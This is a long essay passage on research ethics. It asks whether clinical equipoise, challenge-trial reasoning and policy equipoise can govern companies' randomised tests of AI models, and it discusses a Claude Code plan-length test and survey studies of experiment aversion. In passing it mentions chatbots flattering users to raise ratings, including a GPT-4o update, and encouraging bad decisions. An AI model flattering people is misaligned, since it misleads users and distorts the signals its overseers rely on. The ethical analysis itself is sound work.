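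London and colleagues try to settle such cases by requiring that a reasonable minority favour each side. This rule clearly allows a trial when opinion is split 60 to 40, and probably stops it at 97 to 3. They admit that counting opinions hides some differences. For example, two experts may both be 90% confident in A, one because A almost certainly helps a little and the other because it might be a cure. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* raises a related puzzle about I-SPY2, a cancer trial that passed drugs on to a larger randomised trial once their estimated chance of success exceeded 85%. On Fried's view, a doctor with that estimate could hardly randomise anyone, while on Freedman's it would depend on whether responsible experts still disagreed.

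Despite his criticism of Freedman, Gelfand (2019) argues in *A partial defense of clinical equipoise* that a slightly modified version of the equipoise requirement is justified. Shamy and Fedyk (2018), in *Equipoise and the Ethical Justification of RCTs*, would rather abandon it. They argue that if nobody has found an accepted way to apply it in three decades, nobody is likely to. That seems premature, since London and colleagues proposed a fairly precise condition five years later. Vagueness also gives little reason to prefer Franklin Miller and Brody's "favourable risk" standard, which is at least as vague.

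### Giving up a little for other people

In 1979 the statistician Paul Meier suggested that most people would give up a little expected benefit for the sake of knowledge. Freedman doubted that enough patients would. If patients knowingly accept the loss, it is hard to see whom the trial wrongs.

During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, Doctors Without Borders opposed randomised trials in the affected countries as ethically indefensible. In *Individually-Randomized Controlled Trials of Vaccines Against the Next Outbreak* (2017), the bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch defend such trials for vaccines, even with a placebo arm and without equipoise. They ask critics to consider a participant's chances before random assignment. If an unvaccinated person has a 2% chance of infection and the vaccine would halve it, someone who joins a trial with even odds of getting the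 vaccine has a 1.5% chance. Participants who get the placebo are no worse off than if there had been no trial.

London lists their paper among works that mistake equipoise for an evenly balanced judgment. That criticism answers part of their case, because clinical equipoise already allows trials in which one arm looks better, but it doesn't address cases where all the experts prefer the same arm.

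Those cases became pressing once the first Covid-19 vaccines proved effective. In *How to Test Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Vaccines Ethically*, Eyal and Lipsitch (2021) imagine comparing a proven vaccine with a new one that has a slightly higher risk of mild side effects but needs no cold storage. Some had warned that cold-storage requirements could leave three billion people without a vaccine. Each participant would do slightly better with the proven vaccine, but their "autonomous altruistic consent" would excuse the small loss.

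London could probably allow this trial too if it risked only mild side effects, since those don't threaten anyone's basic interests. The disagreement begins with larger risks. Eyal and Lipsitch hold that researchers may impose more risk on informed, willing participants, and that even a risk that is "not so low" can be reasonable when billions stand to benefit. But they doubt that thousands of people would agree to such a risk, so their view on recruitment is close to Freedman's.

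*Confusions in the equipoise concept* (Chambers, 2011) reports a bolder argument that informed consent protects participants well enough without equipoise. Few codes of research ethics accept this. Różyńska reads the pre-2000 versions of the Declaration of Helsinki as setting two separate limits on research that offers subjects no medical benefit: researchers need the consent of competent people to expose them to its risks, and even with consent may not expose them to a significant risk of death or serious, irreversible damage.

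### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. No doctor would recommend infection to a healthy patient. If every procedure in a study had to be good medical care, all challenge trials would be wrong.

Defenders of equipoise usually allow challenge trials, which deliberately infect healthy volunteers, by treating the infection as a scientific procedure rather than a treatment, so that equipoise doesn't apply to it. Franklin Miller and Brody fairly object that it is strange to permit making a healthy person ill while forbidding six weeks on a placebo for someone who understands and accepts the risk. They support challenge trials that have scientific merit, a review board's approval, careful monitoring and informed consent. But the trials they describe typically use infections that clear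 up by themselves or that drugs can cure.

Covid-19 was a harder case for both sides because doctors had no reliable cure early in the pandemic. Thousands of healthy people still volunteered to be deliberately infected in challenge trials. In *Covid-19 vaccines*, O'Neill McPartlin, Morrison and colleagues debate whether researchers should have accepted these offers. O'Neill McPartlin, Morrison and Rohrig urge readers to embrace the volunteers' altruism, while Weijer, who defends equipoise, calls such trials dangerous and unjustified. Eyal and Lipsitch point out that challenge trials need far fewer people than ordinary vaccine trials, and that volunteers can stay isolated while they are infectious.

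If the infection would kill one in 10,000 healthy young volunteers and the trial needs 100 of them, there is about a 1% chance that someone dies. Asking whether experts disagree about the merits of being infected doesn't help anyone decide whether that risk is acceptable. Under London's wider theory, the risk should not exceed what society accepts in similar, properly supervised activities that serve others. He suggests volunteer firefighters and paramedics as comparisons, though he thinks the most dangerous things they do may be too dangerous for research. Franklin Miller and Brody would ask whether the risk was excessive for the knowledge gained. Like London, they give no figure.

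Challenge trials therefore count against equipoise as a rule for all research, but not as a rule about which treatments sick people may receive. They also show how much the critics rely on consent.

### When nobody has agreed

If the investigators secretly infected the same 100 people, the risk and the scientific value would be the same, but none of these defences would justify the trial, because each relies on volunteers who understood and accepted the danger.

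A company that silently gives some users a version its own experts agree is worse is in a similar position, even if the harm is much smaller. It can correctly say that it isn't a doctor and doesn't owe its users medical care. But the standard that Franklin Miller and Brody propose in place of equipoise includes informed consent, independent review and the freedom to withdraw. The company cannot use their argument to reject equipoise without also accepting those conditions.

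One of Eyal and Lipsitch's arguments, which depends less on consent, is that subjects have less to complain about if a trial improves some people's prospects and leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it. A silent test might meet that condition if the control group kept the current version and everyone else got one that experts thought better. It would fail the condition if it moved people to a version that experts thought worse.

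When researchers test options on people without their consent, it matters more that every option is a decent one. *Ethical considerations in conducting surgical research* treats equipoise as relevant to whether researchers may waive or postpone consent in emergency surgery, where patients may be too ill to decide, if the two operations are reasonably comparable and surgeons already use both. But having two acceptable options isn't the same as having the patient's permission, and the patient might have had their own reasons for refusing one of them.

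## Whether equipoise can govern tests of AI models

When a company tests a model on people who haven't agreed to it, those people depend on the company to make every version a reasonable one to receive. Equipoise offers a way to decide what counts as reasonable when experts disagree. Carrying it over from medicine takes an argument with four premises:

1. The company owes its users concern for their welfare.
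2. There is a community of informed, responsible experts who can judge which version is better.
3. The test compares the versions by what is good for users.
4. Each version is admissible for every user who may receive it, meaning that at least one responsible group of these experts would recommend it for that person.

If all four conditions hold, random assignment gives nobody a version that every responsible expert would have advised against. If the company owes users no concern, it has no reason to care about equipoise. If there are no competent judges, or the test measures something other than welfare, nobody can tell whether equipoise exists. If a version is inadmissible for some of the people who may get it, the test breaks the rule.

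### What a company owes the people it tests on

Freedman could take the duty of concern for granted, because doctors have one towards their patients. The fullest attempt to apply equipoise without doctors comes from social policy. In 2010 New York City ran a trial of Homebase, a programme that helps households at risk of homelessness with things like rent arrears and legal referrals. The city randomly chose 208 of 415 households to get the help and withheld it from the rest. Critics thought it wrong to deny people help that seemed to work. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), the philosopher Douglas MacKay observed that critics of medical trials could appeal to clinical equipoise in making this complaint, while critics of the housing trial had nothing similar.

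MacKay proposed a principle of "policy equipoise" for trials of policies that provide what justice requires, such as housing or education. The principle compares every arm with the best proven policy that the government could sustain on a just budget without violating anyone's rights. That policy is what people ought to get, which may be better than what they get now. For each arm, experts must either reasonably disagree about whether it works better than that policy or know that it does. MacKay gives no final verdict on Homebase. The verdict depends on whether experts could reasonably doubt that the programme was better than nothing, and whether a fairly funded city could have offered it to everyone eligible. MacKay later came to treat policy equipoise as one way to justify random assignment, rather than as a condition that every policy trial must meet.

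Social scientists are not their subjects' doctors, so MacKay bases the principle on what governments owe their residents. He also considers a broader basis suggested by the philosopher Rebecca Kukla, who holds that investigators, simply as human beings, have a duty not to knowingly prevent participants from getting care they are entitled to. MacKay objects that a trial prevents people from getting such care only if they could otherwise have had it. If they couldn't, withholding it would be wrong only if the investigators had a duty to provide it, which is a lot to ask of a private person. He adds that his own argument has no immediate implications for trials that no government runs, authorises or funds.

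An AI company can't simply adopt policy equipoise, because it isn't a government and nobody has a right to the best chatbot it could build. *Why it's time to stop considering Evidence-Based Policy and Evidence-Based Medicine* goes further and argues that clinical equipoise can have no policy equivalent.

But Kukla's modest duty may fit a software company better than a researcher in a poor country. MacKay objected that some participants have nothing to lose, since they would have gone without care anyway. Users of a working product do have something to lose, because the company takes away the current version when it assigns them to another. The company could answer that its terms of service let it change the product whenever it likes. Even if that settles what it owes them by contract, it doesn't settle whether the company may knowingly give someone worse advice about a medicine while they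 trust it as much as before.

So the premise about concern seems to hold in a limited form. A company should not knowingly make users worse off in ways that matter to their health, safety or livelihood, particularly when they can't see the change and so can't protect themselves. But unlike a doctor, it need not give each person whatever would be best for them. London's version of equipoise has about the same scope, since it applies only where basic interests are at stake.

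### Who the experts are when only staff have seen the model

Freedman's experts work for many hospitals and can all read the same published evidence. When a company is about to test a new version, often only its staff and perhaps a few outside testers have used it. The staff know the model best and may honestly disagree about it, but they share an employer, most of their evidence and an interest in releasing the version. Disagreement among engineers on one team is therefore weaker evidence that a question is open than disagreement among experts at different hospitals.

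Secrecy can also make it too easy to claim uncertainty. Under MacKay's principle, a trial arm is acceptable if experts have no evidence about whether it is better or worse. To the objection that every untried policy would then pass automatically, he replies that investigators usually do have evidence, from trials elsewhere or from other kinds of study. But a company with an unreleased model can ensure that no evidence exists by not looking for any. Its ignorance should count as equipoise only after it has run the checks that put no user at risk.

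People who run A/B tests have another reason to think they are nearly always uncertain. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020), a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, opens with a test of longer ad titles on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had a large effect. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but that a simple change with an effect that large comes along only once every few years. The book's chapter *Ethics in Controlled Experiments* discusses equipoise alongside risk, and offers questions to help everyone from executives to data scientists decide when to consult an expert on the ethics of an experiment.

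If nobody can predict which version will win, every test is in equipoise and the requirement rules nothing out. But judging answers doesn't require predicting clicks. A pharmacist who reads two replies about mixing painkillers with alcohol can often say which is dangerous without knowing how the model works. This suggests that the relevant experts are people who know the subject of the questions. A company could put 200 invented questions about medicines to both versions and ask pharmacists outside the company to compare the replies, without telling them which version wrote which. If they all prefer the old version's replies, there is no equipoise for questions about medicines, even if the engineers disagree.

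This works less well for harms that build up slowly. A psychologist who reads single replies may not be able to tell whether a warmer version of a model will make lonely people more dependent on it after three months. Experts may have only hunches about that, and a trial might be the only way to find out.

The experts would also have to know what people will use the model for. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (2021) calls it "very difficult" to determine whether equipoise exists for embryo-selection models, especially opaque ones, partly because this requires knowing exactly when a clinic would use the AI. A fertility clinic could specify this, but people use chatbots for almost anything, so experts would have to judge equipoise separately for each use. They might find it for legal questions but not for medical ones.

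Experts on medical AI mostly seem untroubled by these problems. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers surveys in rounds, sees a summary of the group's views and then meets to discuss them. The 14 panellists, 12 of whom answered the first survey, considered a trial of software that examines photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes, with no specialist checking the result. One question was based on the idea that equipoise is hard to establish for AI tools because researchers must consider the setting as well as the tool. Most who answered thought the problem was much the same as for other medical treatments, and one wrote that there was "not really that much different to other interventions in medicine".

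Their confidence makes sense for that software because it does one job, doctors can check whether the damage is there, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already authorised the tool for adults. But in the second survey, the panel split almost evenly over whether evaluating a clinical AI tool differs significantly from evaluating any other treatment. The health researcher Clair Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, points out that the panel was small, entirely American and concerned with a single disease. The study is some evidence that equipoise can work for an AI tool with a narrow medical purpose, but little evidence about whether it can work for a chatbot.

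Good offline results need not end equipoise, and on this point medical trials do support companies. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) describes an AI system for diagnosing childhood cataracts that looked better than doctors in an earlier study but was less accurate than senior consultants in a randomised trial. A developer whose new version wins every offline test, or a colleague who distrusts the scores, can therefore still be honestly unsure whether the new version is better.

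A similar question arises between the stages of a rollout. The Transfer Project's *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* uses a definition on which equipoise exists when "reasonable and informed stakeholders disagree on the optimal policy", and discusses whether this can still be true when a programme has succeeded in a small trial and officials want to expand it. For a chatbot, the answer probably depends on who took part in the trial. If a new version did well with 5,000 professional programmers who volunteered, experts may agree that it suits programmers but still not know how well it will suit teenagers.

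### Better for users or better for the company

Suppose the new version of a chatbot gets a thumbs-up on 84% of rated answers, compared with 80% for the current one. More of its users return the next day, and it costs a third less to run. But pharmacists find serious errors in 3% of its answers about medicines, up from 1%. The growth team wants to release it, but the safety team is opposed.

Equipoise requires experts to disagree about which version is better for the person who gets it. Both teams may well agree that the current version is better for someone asking about a medicine. They disagree about what the company should care about, so their disagreement does not amount to equipoise.

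The measures easiest for companies to collect are only loosely related to welfare. Flattery can raise ratings, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update, and people may return because they rely on the chatbot for companionship. Lower running costs benefit the company first, though users also gain if it passes on the savings as lower prices or higher usage limits. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say revenue was "a key component" of Bing's overall measure of success, though not enough by itself.

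Price tests show that a company can be uncertain when its customers are not. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of A/B tests, describes how Amazon randomly varied the prices of DVDs in 2000 to see how demand would respond. Amazon didn't know which price would serve it best, but every customer would have known that the lower price was better for them. The test was never in equipoise from the buyer's point of view, though London's rule wouldn't forbid it, because nobody's basic interests depend on the price of a DVD.

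Medical researchers also sometimes measure the wrong thing. Genin and Grote note that many studies of medical AI measure diagnostic accuracy, even though the effect on patients may be unclear. An AI system that finds more tiny growths in the bowel may prevent cancers or lead to unnecessary surgery. Several of Nichol and colleagues' panellists therefore thought equipoise should concern the follow-up tests and care, though two thought screening alone could be enough. Sullivan would compare everything that happens to patients when the AI tool is used and when it isn't, including whether they get treated.

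The equivalent for a chatbot would be what people do after the conversation, such as whether they take the right dose or see a doctor in time. Companies seldom find this out, so they have to use substitutes. A substitute is acceptable if there is some evidence that it rises and falls with users' welfare. For questions about medicines, the rate of serious errors is probably an acceptable substitute, unlike the number of messages per day.

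Whether a test is fair also depends on what the new model is compared with. Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, interviewed 11 investigators with experience of trials of AI eye screening. One wondered what the control group should get when a hospital already uses an AI tool, since the trial would then compare one AI with another. Chatbot tests nearly always do that, and experts might be evenly divided between two versions that both handle suicidal users badly. MacKay's policy equipoise would solve this problem, because it compares each arm with the best available option. If the company has a third version that handles those users well and could afford to run it, disagreement over the other two doesn't justify testing them.

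Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a different standard that needs no panel of experts. They imagine a team choosing among several possible ways to test a system. The value *u* of a test *a* is

*u*(*a*) = E[information gained] − Σ *w*ⱼ E[harm of type *j*] − E[cost]

where E means the expected amount and each *w*ⱼ is the weight the team gives to a type of harm, such as lost privacy or unfairness. The team should pick the test with the highest value. This has the advantage of making the team consider alternatives. If simulated users would teach it nearly as much as real ones, the simulation wins because it harms nobody, whereas a team that asks only about equipoise might never consider it.

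But the sum also lets a company justify tests that equipoise forbids, because sufficiently valuable information can outweigh the harm of giving people a version that every expert considers worse. The sum also includes the company's own expenses, so savings can outweigh some harm too, and the company chooses the weights. Gupta and colleagues intend the formula to raise questions and don't claim that it makes the right choice easy to identify. They also warn that two tests with the same total harm may spread it very differently, which is a serious problem for tests of chatbots.

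### Better on average and worse for a few

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, 2% of whom are in acute distress, and the company moves a random half of all users to a new version. Suppose also that the company could tell after each conversation whether the user was better off for it.

| Users | Share of all users | Better off with current version | Better off with new version |
|---|---|---|---|
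| Not in acute distress | 98% | 80% | 84% |
| In acute distress | 2% | 70% | 50% |
| Everyone | 100% | 79.8% | 83.3% |

The new version does better by 3.5 points overall. But about 1,000 people in acute distress receive it, and it fails to help 200 of them whom the current version would have helped. This barely affects the average. Even if the new version failed all 1,000, it would still be ahead by 2.5 points.

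Splits like this happen. Genin and Grote describe a study in which dermatologists used an AI tool to diagnose skin cancer. Less experienced dermatologists benefited a good deal. Experienced dermatologists gained only slightly overall, and they did worse with the tool when they had been confident of their own diagnosis, because it rarely changed their minds and tended to mislead them when it did. *Beyond ATE* gives the example of a new feature that makes expert users more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away. Nichol and colleagues mention a model for reading chest X-rays that missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in those on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes.

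Testers can easily overlook such groups. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of 130 FDA-approved medical AI devices, 93 of which had not been evaluated at more than one site.

In the invented example, the new version is admissible for 98% of users. If the experts know the figures in the table, it is inadmissible for the other 2%. Like London's patient with damaged kidneys, those users should stay out of the test and keep the current version. A doctor can test a patient's kidneys before enrolment, but a chatbot company often can't tell who is in distress until they say something, and some never do.

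The company could use software to spot signs of distress and keep those users out of the test. If the software caught nine in ten, about 100 people in distress would still get the new version, and the new version would fail about 20 whom the current one would have helped. On a very strict reading of London's principles, the test would still be wrong because it gives some people a version that is inadmissible for them, even though the odds of that are lower. On the same reading, nearly every test and every release would be wrong, since almost any change is worse for somebody.

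On a more sensible reading, a version is judged by what the company knows, or could reasonably find out, about the person. Doctors similarly check for known dangers before they prescribe, and they haven't wronged a patient whose rare allergy no reasonable check would have revealed. A company couldn't use this defence if it never looked for signs of distress, or if it could easily have avoided the problem, for example by using the current version for any conversation about self-harm, whichever arm the user is in.

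Nichol and colleagues' panel strongly agreed that trials should establish how risks fall on different populations. Sullivan wants investigators to decide in advance whether they will change a tool, restrict its use, monitor it more closely or not deploy it if it performs worse for one group. In a chatbot test, this would work as a stopping rule for each group. Without one, a company that sees a 3.5-point gain overall will be tempted to explain away a loss in one group.

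### The 40-line plans

These questions arose in March 2026, when Anthropic ran a test in Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude Code has a "plan mode" that separates design from programming. Anthropic's *Plan mode* explains that the model can't edit any files until the engineer accepts its plan, so people can correct the design while "changing course is still a matter of editing a document". The test limited plans to 40 lines for a few thousand users.

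One of them complained publicly that their plans had become terse and less useful, and that the company had changed, without telling them, a tool they paid for and used every day. The Anthropic engineer responsible for the test replied. The engineer had hypothesized that shorter plans would make people reach their rate limits (caps on a subscriber's usage in a given period) less often, while the finished work stayed about as good. Early results showed little effect on how often people reached the limits, so the engineer ended the test.

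Equipoise here would mean honest disagreement among experts about the two versions. Unusually, many of those experts were outside the company, because experienced programmers can judge a plan for themselves. They did disagree about planning. *How I Use Claude Code* (Tane, 2026), published in February, called the separation of planning from execution "the single most important thing I do", and Tane refused to let the model write any code until he had approved a written plan. A month later, *Plan Mode Is A Trap* (Kellogg, 2026) argued that plan mode feels good but draws people into needless complexity. At least officially, Anthropic agreed with Tane, and its *Best practices* recommends planning first "to avoid solving the wrong problem".

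However, that disagreement was about whether to use plan mode, while the test concerned how long plans should be for people who had already chosen it. Someone who thinks plan mode is a mistake isn't necessarily recommending shorter plans to those who like it. There is still a reasonable case for the limit, because engineers may read a short plan more carefully than a long one. The sample plan in Anthropic's guide, which lists the files to change, the order of work, the risks and the tests, would easily fit within 40 lines, but a plan for a change that affects dozens of files might not. The question was probably open for users in general, but an expert seems less likely to recommend the limit to someone who relied on detailed plans for large projects.

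The measure of success was partly about users' welfare. Hitting a rate limit can stop someone's work for hours, so fewer interruptions would have benefited users, and shorter plans might also have saved Anthropic money. But the reason for ending the test concerned only the rate limits and didn't settle whether shorter plans led to worse software, which was the complaint. Freedman's second condition, that a trial should be able to resolve the dispute, was therefore only half met. Stopping was still sensible, because without the expected benefit there was no reason to keep exposing people to possibly worse software.

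Anthropic's other changes to Claude Code that March, including the lower default reasoning setting, may have made it hard for users whose results got worse to know which change was responsible. The company's later instruction to keep answers short caused problems, which suggests that length limits can do harm that the people who set them don't expect, though it doesn't show that the 40-line limit did any.

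On balance, the test came fairly close to meeting the analogue of equipoise. It probably fell short for people who depended on long plans, whom Anthropic might have identified from their past use. The stakes were low enough that London's version wouldn't have required equipoise for most of those involved, since a poor plan usually means some lost time and annoyance for a programmer. Much of the complaint had little to do with which version was better. A person can object to being tested without notice or a way to opt out even when experts are evenly divided on that question.

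### A rule that companies could follow

Equipoise can govern some tests of AI models, though it needs rewording. The rule should apply only when the stakes are serious, because a company can't convene experts for every change of wording. Some of the experts have to come from outside, which means showing them an unreleased model or at least its answers. Companies may resist this for commercial reasons, but they already let outsiders test some models for dangerous abilities, and a few hundred answers would reveal much less than full access. In its most defensible form, the rule might read:

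When versions of a model may differ in ways that seriously affect people's health, safety or livelihood, a company may randomly assign users to them only if informed experts, including some independent of the company, reasonably disagree about which is better for those users. The disagreement must remain after all practical checks that put no user at risk. For every group of users the company can reasonably identify, each version must be one that some of these experts would recommend over anything else the company could reasonably provide. The test must also be capable of helping to settle the disagreement.

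The rule would allow most A/B tests, including nearly all tests of layout and tone. It would stop a company from testing a new version on suicidal users if every clinician who had compared the two versions' answers preferred the current version's, even if the test involved only 0.1% of those users and the new version was better for everyone else.

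## Whether testing a model is worse than releasing it to everyone

A company could avoid the equipoise rule by not assigning anyone at random. The rule would stop it from testing a dangerous version on a few suicidal users but, taken literally, wouldn't stop it from giving that version to all of them, which would be far worse. Yet people often get angry about experiments but not about similar changes made for everyone without testing.

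### The A/B illusion

In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), the bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued that people object when an organisation compares two practices, even though they would accept either one if the organisation imposed it on everyone without evidence. She called this pattern the "A/B illusion".

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a test in which the publisher Pearson randomly gave students at different schools one of three versions of its mathematics and computer science software. Two versions showed encouraging messages while students worked on problems, and the third showed none, like the existing software. The test drew public criticism after the media reported it. Meyer and her colleagues know of no complaints about the old software, and they doubt anyone would have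 complained if Pearson had added the messages for everyone. Adding them might have been a mistake, because the students who saw no messages attempted more problems, though that doesn't show they learned more.

With its assumptions spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The company may give version A to everyone without testing it.
2. The company may give version B to everyone without testing it.
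3. In a test, each user gets A or B, and has no less say in the matter than under a release to everyone.
4. The test does nothing else that wrongs anyone.
5. Therefore the test wrongs nobody, and it may also show which version is better.

*Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom experiments, similarly describes a teacher who tries something new on a whole class as running an uncontrolled experiment. The students face the same risk of worse teaching as in a controlled experiment, but the teacher can't tell whether the method or the particular class caused the result.

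In a staged rollout, A is the current model and B is the new one. If the company may replace A with B overnight, it may also give B to some users first and compare the results. But this argument doesn't show that the company may replace A overnight. Someone who objects to the test can consistently object at least as much to releasing B untested. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before an organisation imposes an untested policy on anyone.

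The argument does show that rules shouldn't be stricter for tests than for releases, because that would reward companies for not finding out what their models do. The equipoise rule therefore needs a counterpart for releases. If no independent expert would recommend a version for suicidal users, the company shouldn't give it to them in a test or a general release.

In slides from a 2019 talk, *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, Meyer also makes the stronger claim that organisations with captive audiences, including businesses and schools, often have an ethical obligation to experiment. That seems right when the organisation is going to make the change anyway, but it gives no reason to make the change.

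### Do people object to the test itself?

Meyer and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 people. Most were Americans recruited online, and the rest were staff of Geisinger, a large US health system. Each participant read one of three versions of a short story, assigned at random, in which a decision-maker gave everyone A, gave everyone B, or ran a randomised experiment to compare them. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

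In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters. The director either printed safety precautions on doctors' badges, put them on posters, or randomly assigned patients to one of the two. The badges got an average rating of 3.93, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74.

Another 2,270 people read about seven subjects outside ordinary medical care. They rated the experiment lower than the policies in every subject except basic income. For self-driving cars, 28% objected to the experiment, while about 12% and 19% objected to the two designs. Education and scientific literacy made almost no difference, and clinicians reacted much as other people did.

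Participants also explained their ratings, and the researchers classified the comments from four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, although neither kind of story mentioned consent. Another common complaint, from 24%, was that the decision-maker was "playing with lives" or treating people like "guinea pigs". Almost a tenth of participants thought that experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* suggests that people may find it unsettling when those in power admit that they need a test, as an AI company does whenever it runs one.

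Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Critical Condition*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In six studies, people judged either a change in corporate policy or an experiment that tested it. When people accepted all the changes being tested, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found a change unacceptable, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly than the change. In an Esade interview, *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Uri Simonsohn gives the example of an employer who wants staff to go to the gym. People accept payments for going but dislike fines for not going, and they judge experiments with payments or fines the same way.

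### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because an experiment can draw objections from everyone who objects to either option, even if none of them objects to experiments themselves. *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) gives the example of an experiment that serves people a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30% of people, but the experiment is objectionable to 60%.

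Dietvorst and his colleagues therefore argued that researchers should compare each person's rating of the experiment with that person's rating of the policy they like less. Each participant in the 2019 studies had rated only one option, so they reconstructed the comparison by pairing ratings from different people, using 99 new respondents to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policies, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared. Meyer's team objected to describing this as a fix for a problem in their analysis.

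Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then made the comparison directly by showing 1,955 people all three options in one of five scenarios.

| Scenario | Average rating of each person's less-liked policy | Average rating of the experiment | Ranked the experiment best | Ranked the experiment worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
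| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.86 | 3.47 | 59% | 37% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 23% | 55% |
| Employee retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 42% | 31% |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. This is a hard test to meet, because random variation in the two policy ratings tends to make the lower one lower still. Genetic testing and retirement plans were among the scenarios where the reconstruction had found no aversion, so the direct measurement is evidence against the reconstruction in those two.

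Averages can mislead. In the walk-in clinic case, most people ranked the experiment best, but those who disliked it rated it so low that it had the worst average. Overall, 37% of participants rated the experiment below both policies. That figure is less striking than it looks, because the experiment would come last up to a third of the time if people had no real preference and their ratings varied at random. It is more telling that 24% called the experiment inappropriate while objecting to neither policy.

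Later studies found that the effect depends on the setting. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar et al., 2023) challenged the earlier findings after one direct replication and six looser ones. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that the direct replication had succeeded. The looser ones had changed many things at once, for example by asking people to judge several hospitals on six measures, so nobody could tell which change had weakened the effect. By May 2024, when *Reply to Vogt et al* appeared, the two sides were also arguing about what it means for a phenomenon to generalise.

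For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,909 members of the public and 2,149 clinicians during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Both groups rated experiments comparing masking rules lower than the rule they liked less. Neither group showed this aversion to a trial comparing two kinds of vaccine, and 65% of the public ranked that trial as the best option. Perhaps people accept a test more readily when they can see that nobody knows which option is better. Across all the scenarios, 28% to 57% of participants rated the experiment below both options and 6% to 35% rated it above both, and the second group was never larger than the first.

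Vogt's team also offers an explanation for Mažar's results. Mažar's participants said how likely they would be to choose treatment at a hospital running a trial, and having a choice may have made the trial more acceptable. In separate work, Vogt and some of the same colleagues found that people disliked experiments less when the story specified prior consent, though some dislike remained.

The wording of the questions may matter as well. In one of their studies, Mislavsky and colleagues planned to ask whether it was "okay for Amazon to do this". People may tolerate more from an online shop than from a hospital, and "okay" is a weaker standard than "appropriate".

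A sizeable minority of people probably do dislike experiments themselves, but bad policies cause some of the anger that critics blame on experimentation. None of these surveys asked about chatbots. In the closest comparison, self-driving cars, people rated the experiment above the design they liked less, although 16% objected only to the experiment. Esade quotes Simonsohn's advice to companies that users "won't mind being 'guinea pigs'" as long as nobody gets hurt. That looks too confident, but Meyer and colleagues raise a serious worry on the other side, that decision-makers who expect objections may run their tests in secret or skip them.

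### Where the comparison breaks down

The argument fails when it would be wrong to impose one of the versions on everybody. If it is wrong for an employer to fine all its staff for missing the gym, it is also wrong to fine half of them to see what happens. Fining a smaller share would still be wrong under London's rule against impermissible gambles. Dietvorst and colleagues think the famous corporate scandals, including Facebook's experiment with users' emotions, involved treatment that would have been wrong to impose on everybody. The dating site OkCupid had lied to customers about how well they matched a potential date, which would have been objectionable even without an experiment.

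People can also accept a version because they don't know enough about it. A chatbot that flatters its users may seem pleasant to anyone who reads a few of its answers. If those readers would object once they learned that the chatbot encourages bad decisions, their first reaction is poor evidence that it would be acceptable for the company to release it.

Even when both versions are acceptable for everyone, giving them to different people can be unfair. Suppose a company tests a better tutoring model on half the students preparing for a competitive exam. The other half keep a good tutor but lose places to students who got the better one. A release to everyone wouldn't have put them at that disadvantage. The argument that testing is no worse than a full release assumes that a version is worth the same to a user whatever other users get. That is roughly true of advice about medicines but not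 of help with exams or job applications.

Sometimes keeping the current model is better than either testing a new one or releasing it to everyone. Suppose a company has two candidates to replace its current model, and its testers find that both make more mistakes about medicines than the current one. Trying them on 10% of users would do less harm than releasing either to everyone, but users would be better off if the company kept the current model.

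A defender of Meyer's argument can reply that releasing either candidate would then be wrong too, so the argument's premises are false and it doesn't apply. This is correct, but it means that a company can't justify a test by comparing it with an untested release until it has shown that the release would have been acceptable. Pointing out that it often releases models that way isn't enough.

In most rollouts, keeping the old model is already one of the options. The neglected options are to test more without users or to repair a fault that testers have already found. If 200 more invented questions would probably reveal whether a new version gives dangerous advice, the company should ask them before it gives the version to anyone. It doesn't have to keep testing forever, since users lose out from delay when the new version is better. But it should run any further check that could change its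 decision and would take little time and money compared with the harm it might prevent.

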